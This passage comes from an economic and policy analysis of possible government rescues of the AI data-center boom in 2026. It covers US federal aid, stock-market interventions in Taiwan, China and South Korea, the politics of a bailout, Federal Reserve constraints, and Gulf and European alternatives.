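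| November 2025 | The Energy Department lends money to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island that will supply Microsoft | $1 billion |
| December 2025 | Trump orders the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws | – |

The three sums total $11.5 billion, or 1.4% of what Capital Economics expects the hyperscalers to spend in 2026. Much of the Intel money came from grants the government had already promised, and none of the $11.5 billion went to an AI developer or a data center owner.

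Federal land could be more valuable than the money because counties can't use zoning to block data centers there. The four sites include the Oak Ridge reservation in Tennessee and the Idaho National Laboratory. Developers there still need electricity and water, and most of their planned projects are elsewhere.

Attempts to override state AI laws have so far done little for data center builders. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. In an order that December, Trump asked his advisers to draft a law overriding state rules but to leave state control over data centers largely alone. Even if Congress had passed that law, Texas could have paused its approvals.

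In November 2026, Congress was considering a permitting bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, 2026), published in *The Nation*, described it as full of giveaways to the industry. Faster permits are the help developers most need after the midterms, and they cost taxpayers much less than loans. But the permit refusals that worry investors come mainly from states and counties, which Congress can only partly override.

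The government could also become a bigger customer. Chatham House expects struggling AI companies to turn to defense work, and notes that the Pentagon gave contracts to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2025. Each was worth up to $200 million, so the four together came to at most a thousandth of the hyperscalers' 2026 spending. Military demand might keep one developer in business, but it would have to grow enormously to fill the data centers under construction.

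The White House has at times ruled out a bailout. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might guarantee loans for AI chips. She soon withdrew the remark, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He argued that the country had at least five major developers, so others would replace any that failed. That is a good reason not to save one badly run company, but it wouldn't apply if a policy shock hit all of them.

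A year later, Trump was considering government stakes in AI companies, according to *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* (Kyrylenko, 2026). If the government bought new shares, the company would get cash it never had to repay. If it demanded shares in return for permits or contracts, existing owners would lose part of their company for little new money. Investors can't know which to expect until they see the terms.

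### Share purchases in Asia

Governments in Taiwan, China and South Korea tried to support share prices in November 2026. Companies in Taiwan and South Korea make many of the chips that American data centers use, so their shares fell along with Nvidia's.

| | Main steps | Size | What happened to shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Stabilization fund authorized on November 6, three rounds of limits on short selling | $15 billion fund | Up nearly 6% during trading on November 9, seven-month low on November 20 |
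| China | Record purchases by state investors, cabinet promises more on November 27 | $64 billion in November | Biggest daily gains in more than two years on November 27 |
| South Korea | Looser rules on margin loans, first payments into a stabilization fund on November 30 | $8.1 billion pledged | Up 6.2% on November 30, still about 44% below June's peak |

Taiwan acted first. Its main index had fallen more than 12% in a week, according to EFE's *La Bolsa de Taiwán sube casi el 6 %* (2026). The Taiwanese site Yam News reported that a cabinet spokeswoman linked the turbulence to the American midterms. The rebound on November 9 lasted less than two weeks. After the index dropped 6.2% on November 20, regulators banned most short sales (bets on a falling price) below the previous day's close, according to the Korean site iNews24. American shares also recovered by November 11 and reached their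 low on November 20, so Taiwan's fund may have had little effect on either the rebound or the later fall.

Taiwan's stabilization fund earned 81% on the shares it bought between April 9, 2025 and January 12, 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan stabilization fund nets 81% return from latest market intervention* (2026). It began buying on the day Trump suspended most of his tariffs. This kind of rescue can calm the market and make a profit when the shock is temporary, but if the shock is permanent, the government overpays for the shares.

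China spent the most. Its "national team" is a loose group of state-backed investors led by Central Huijin, part of the country's sovereign wealth fund. Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that the group put $64 billion into exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares (Hwang, 2026, *China's 'National Team' Buys Record $64 Billion of ETFs in November*). *Net Purchases of Share ETFs Approach 800 Billion Yuan* (Zan, 2026) reports that bursts of buying had reversed a day's fall several times since early October. But China's index of leading companies was still down about 20% from late June, according to Reuters' *What is China's 'national team'* (2026).

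South Korea's government was more reluctant, and on October 19 President Lee Jae Myung called direct intervention in the stock market "undesirable" (Lee, 2026, *Taiwan, China tap market rescue funds. Why won't Korea?*). By late November, the main index had lost nearly half its value since June, and banks and other financial companies began paying into a fund of 10.76 trillion won. Foreigners had sold a net 224 trillion won of Korean shares that year, about 21 times the size of the fund (Lee, 2026, *Korea's $8.1 bil. market stabilization fund may fall short of stemming rout*). Still, preparing a fund helped calm the market in 2020, 2022 and 2024 even though the fund bought no shares, so its effect doesn't depend only on its size.

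At the end of October, the Korean index was already about 36% below its record. The midterms therefore can't explain most of its fall, and the index might not recover even if American limits on data centers were reversed.

The United States has no fund like Korea's, which is small relative to the Korean stock market. A U.S. fund of the same size relative to the S&P 500 would need about $150 billion. Even if it worked, it would help the hyperscalers much less than it would help companies that raise money by selling shares.

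### Support as a source of risk

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks government support makes AI investments more fragile. In *Bubble Politics*, written after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, he argues that AI investments depend on government support more than most do. Governments have waived licensing and energy rules for AI companies and influenced how copyright law applies to training. They also buy AI services and bring investors together.

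This support lasts only as long as politicians believe that AI is important and popular. If a new model disappoints, politicians could become less eager to be seen with AI companies, and investors could start to worry about regulation, leading some of them to sell. Opponents of AI, such as environmental groups and unions, could then point to falling share prices as proof that the government wasted its favors, which would weaken support further.

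In Leicht's account, AI companies lose their political allies just when they need them. Pastor and Veronesi's model, in which expected government help works like insurance, predicts the opposite.

Both patterns appeared in November 2026. Trump intervened when Nvidia's shares collapsed, while campaigners urged Democrats to promise never to help. A company's protection may therefore depend on who is in office when it gets into trouble. Leicht's account fits the states better, but the voters who turned against data centers were worried about electricity bills, water and jobs, and most of them probably weren't disappointed by GPT-5.

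Leicht doesn't expect a bust to stop AI progress. He thinks the leading developers would keep most of their staff, and that investors had already committed most of the money for the next few years of building. His argument is therefore mainly about how a political reversal could hurt investors.

### Who would vote for a bailout

Politicians would find it hard to defend giving public money to AI companies. A $100 billion rescue would cost about $750 per American household, and many of those households want fewer data centers.

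Much of the opposition to a bailout comes from the left. In August, Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* that Democrats could build a lasting majority if AI collapsed and they refused to save it. Their organization, the Revolving Door Project, asked Democrats on November 20 to reject a bailout under any circumstances (*RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout*, 2026). Matthew Sherer of the Open Markets Institute had already urged lawmakers in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* to prepare for the industry's demands. Senator Bernie Sanders said that "Big Tech oligarchs" should pay for any rescue themselves.

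Some conservatives object for different reasons. Kyrylenko warned in the right-wing magazine *The New American* that government stakes in AI companies would concentrate power in Washington.

Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, so a large new rescue would need votes from the party whose activists oppose it most. Trump could still use money that Congress has already approved, as the Energy Department did with its loans.

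Public anger doesn't always prevent a bailout, though. On September 29, 2008, the House of Representatives rejected a $700 billion rescue of the financial system, and the S&P 500 fell 8.8% that day. The House passed a revised version four days later. A similar crash might change minds about an AI bailout, especially if it threatened pensions and banks.

Banks hold people's deposits and process their payments, so letting them fail can stop the rest of the economy from working. If a data center owner goes bankrupt, however, its creditors can keep the chips running under a new owner. Congress could protect banks and workers from an AI bust without saving the AI companies, which might be easier to defend to voters. Investors who expect a bailout may therefore not get one, even if the government acts.

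### What the Federal Reserve could do

In most financial crises, the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, can act faster than Congress. Andrew Odlyzko, a historian of bubbles, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the government would probably turn to the central bank again if AI crashed. He warned that another rescue of wealthy investors could increase political polarization.

In late 2026, the Fed was moving toward higher interest rates. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran in February, and by December Brent crude oil had ranged from about $72 to $114 a barrel. It was $94.64 on December 1, according to the Associated Press. Data centers use little oil, but expensive oil raises transport and other costs across the economy. That adds to inflation, which the Fed fights by raising rates.

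On September 16, the Federal Reserve voted 12–0 to raise its main rate to between 3.75% and 4% (Federal Reserve, 2026). It left the rate there in October by a vote of 10–2 (Morningstar, *Text of Fed's October Monetary Policy Statement*, 2026). Nearly all officials then expected a quarter-point increase in December, and two raised the possibility of half a point (ABC News, *Fed minutes*, 2026). By December 8, an increase that week looked almost certain, and the Fed seemed likely to signal at least one more for 2027 (ABC News, *Fed interest rate hike anticipated with inflation remaining stubbornly persistent*, 2026).

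Whether the Fed could switch to cutting rates in an AI bust depends on what is causing the inflation. Hong (2026), in *Kevin Warsh is about to raise rates*, reports that the St. Louis Fed's model attributes it to supply shocks, while the San Francisco Fed's model attributes half of it to demand. If demand is a large part of the cause, a collapse in AI spending would reduce inflation and give the Fed room to cut rates. If the causes are mainly oil and tariffs, prices could keep rising quickly during the bust, and cutting rates would risk making inflation worse.

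Lower interest rates also do little for a blocked data center. A cluster that loses its first year would break even only if the discount rate fell from 10% to 5.4%. The ten-year Treasury yield, the return on lending to the US government for ten years, was 5.05% on December 1, so an investor would have to accept almost no extra return for the risk of owning AI chips.

The law limits more direct help. The Fed can't buy company shares. In an emergency it can lend to businesses, but only with the Treasury's approval and through a program open to many borrowers. It can't lend to insolvent companies, and since 2010 the law has also barred it from setting up a program to save a single company from bankruptcy. In 2020, the Fed used its emergency powers to buy corporate bonds, mainly those of companies with good credit ratings. A similar program would suit Microsoft, which can already borrow easily,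 much better than CoreWeave.

### Long-term rates and the Fed's independence

A president might try to force the Fed to rescue the boom, but that could raise the rates that matter most to builders. The Fed directly controls only very short-term rates. Roughly,

ten-year yield ≈ average short-term rate expected over ten years + term premium

where the term premium is the extra return investors want for tying up their money. Suppose political pressure makes the Fed cut its rate by two points for two years. Investors expect this to cause inflation, which the Fed will have to fight by keeping its rate one point higher for the following eight years. The average expected rate then rises by 0.4 points:

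(2 × −2 + 8 × 1) ÷ 10 = +0.4

Investors would probably also demand a larger term premium, because they could no longer be sure that the Fed would control inflation. A rate cut intended to help companies would then make ten-year borrowing more expensive for them.

In late 2026 this danger was still mostly hypothetical. Scripps News' *Fed poised to raise interest rates despite Trump's demands for cuts* (2026) reported that the Fed was about to raise rates even though Trump had demanded lower ones. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for September show that investors' long-term inflation expectations were stable, when they should have risen if investors had stopped trusting the Fed. Gopinath had listed pressure on the Fed, a weaker dollar and record government debt among the reasons the United States would struggle to handle an AI crash. The debt is probably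 the most serious of these, because the government already pays about 5% to borrow for ten years and would have to borrow more to fund a bailout.

AI companies may themselves be pushing up interest rates, because when they sell a lot of bonds, they compete with the government for the same investors. Treasury yields rose by about 0.35 percentage points before the Fed's September meeting, and the minutes cite market commentary that heavy borrowing for AI data centers was one reason. The minutes also list oil prices, strong economic data and expectations of Fed rate increases, and give no estimate of how much of the rise came from AI.

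If AI borrowing does raise interest rates, the boom is partly limiting itself. In a bust, the effect would reverse, and less borrowing would let rates fall without any decision by the Fed. Lower rates would help home buyers and ordinary businesses right away, but they would help AI companies only if investors were still willing to lend to them.

### Whether another country could take over

If American states keep blocking data centers, companies could build more of them abroad. The Gulf states are the most obvious candidates because they have cheap energy, large state funds and governments that can approve projects quickly. In May 2025, the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. At Van Nieuwerburgh's figure of $41 billion per gigawatt, the campus would cost about $205 billion. But 5 gigawatts is less than 3% of the capacity he expects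 developers to complete in the United States by 2032.

Europe offers less. The European Commission said in February 2025 that it would mobilize €200 billion for AI, mostly from private investors, including €20 billion for a few very large computing centers. Electricity usually costs more in Europe than in the United States, and European developers also wait years for grid connections.

In the extreme case where moratoria freeze 45% of planned American capacity and no projects move, the hyperscalers would spend $450 billion less in 2027 than Capital Economics expects. If the Emirates and Europe each spread their plans over five years, together they would spend about $87 billion a year, or about a fifth of that shortfall. Much of this money isn't additional, because the plans existed before the midterms.

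The two plans also partly compete. Leicht points out that investors are betting both on a few countries that run AI for the whole world and on every country building its own computing capacity. If European governments insist on using European data centers, the campus in Abu Dhabi will have fewer customers.

China could keep its own AI industry growing through an American bust. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told the Bulletin that China was less exposed because its policy focuses on using AI in factories, logistics and public services. But Chinese support would do little for American investors, because China's state-backed investors, known as the national team, buy Chinese shares, and China restricts imports of Nvidia's chips. That support might even hurt American investors if cheaper Chinese models won customers while American developers were short of computing power.

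Relocation works best if American states turn against data centers while Washington still supports them. A company whose Texas site loses its permit can ship its chips to a finished building elsewhere. But advanced chips need an American export license to go to the Gulf. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips, worth a few billion dollars, to each of two companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. If Washington turned against the industry, or wanted to keep computing power at home, it could refuse such licenses.

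The war with Iran also makes it riskier to build data centers in the Gulf, because they are within range of Iranian missiles. High oil prices give Gulf governments more money to invest, as long as they can still ship their oil. Some Gulf money already goes to the United States, where the Emirati fund MGX is one of the original investors in OpenAI's Stargate project. Gulf funds could replace some nervous American shareholders and lenders, but their projects in Texas would need the same permits as any other project there.
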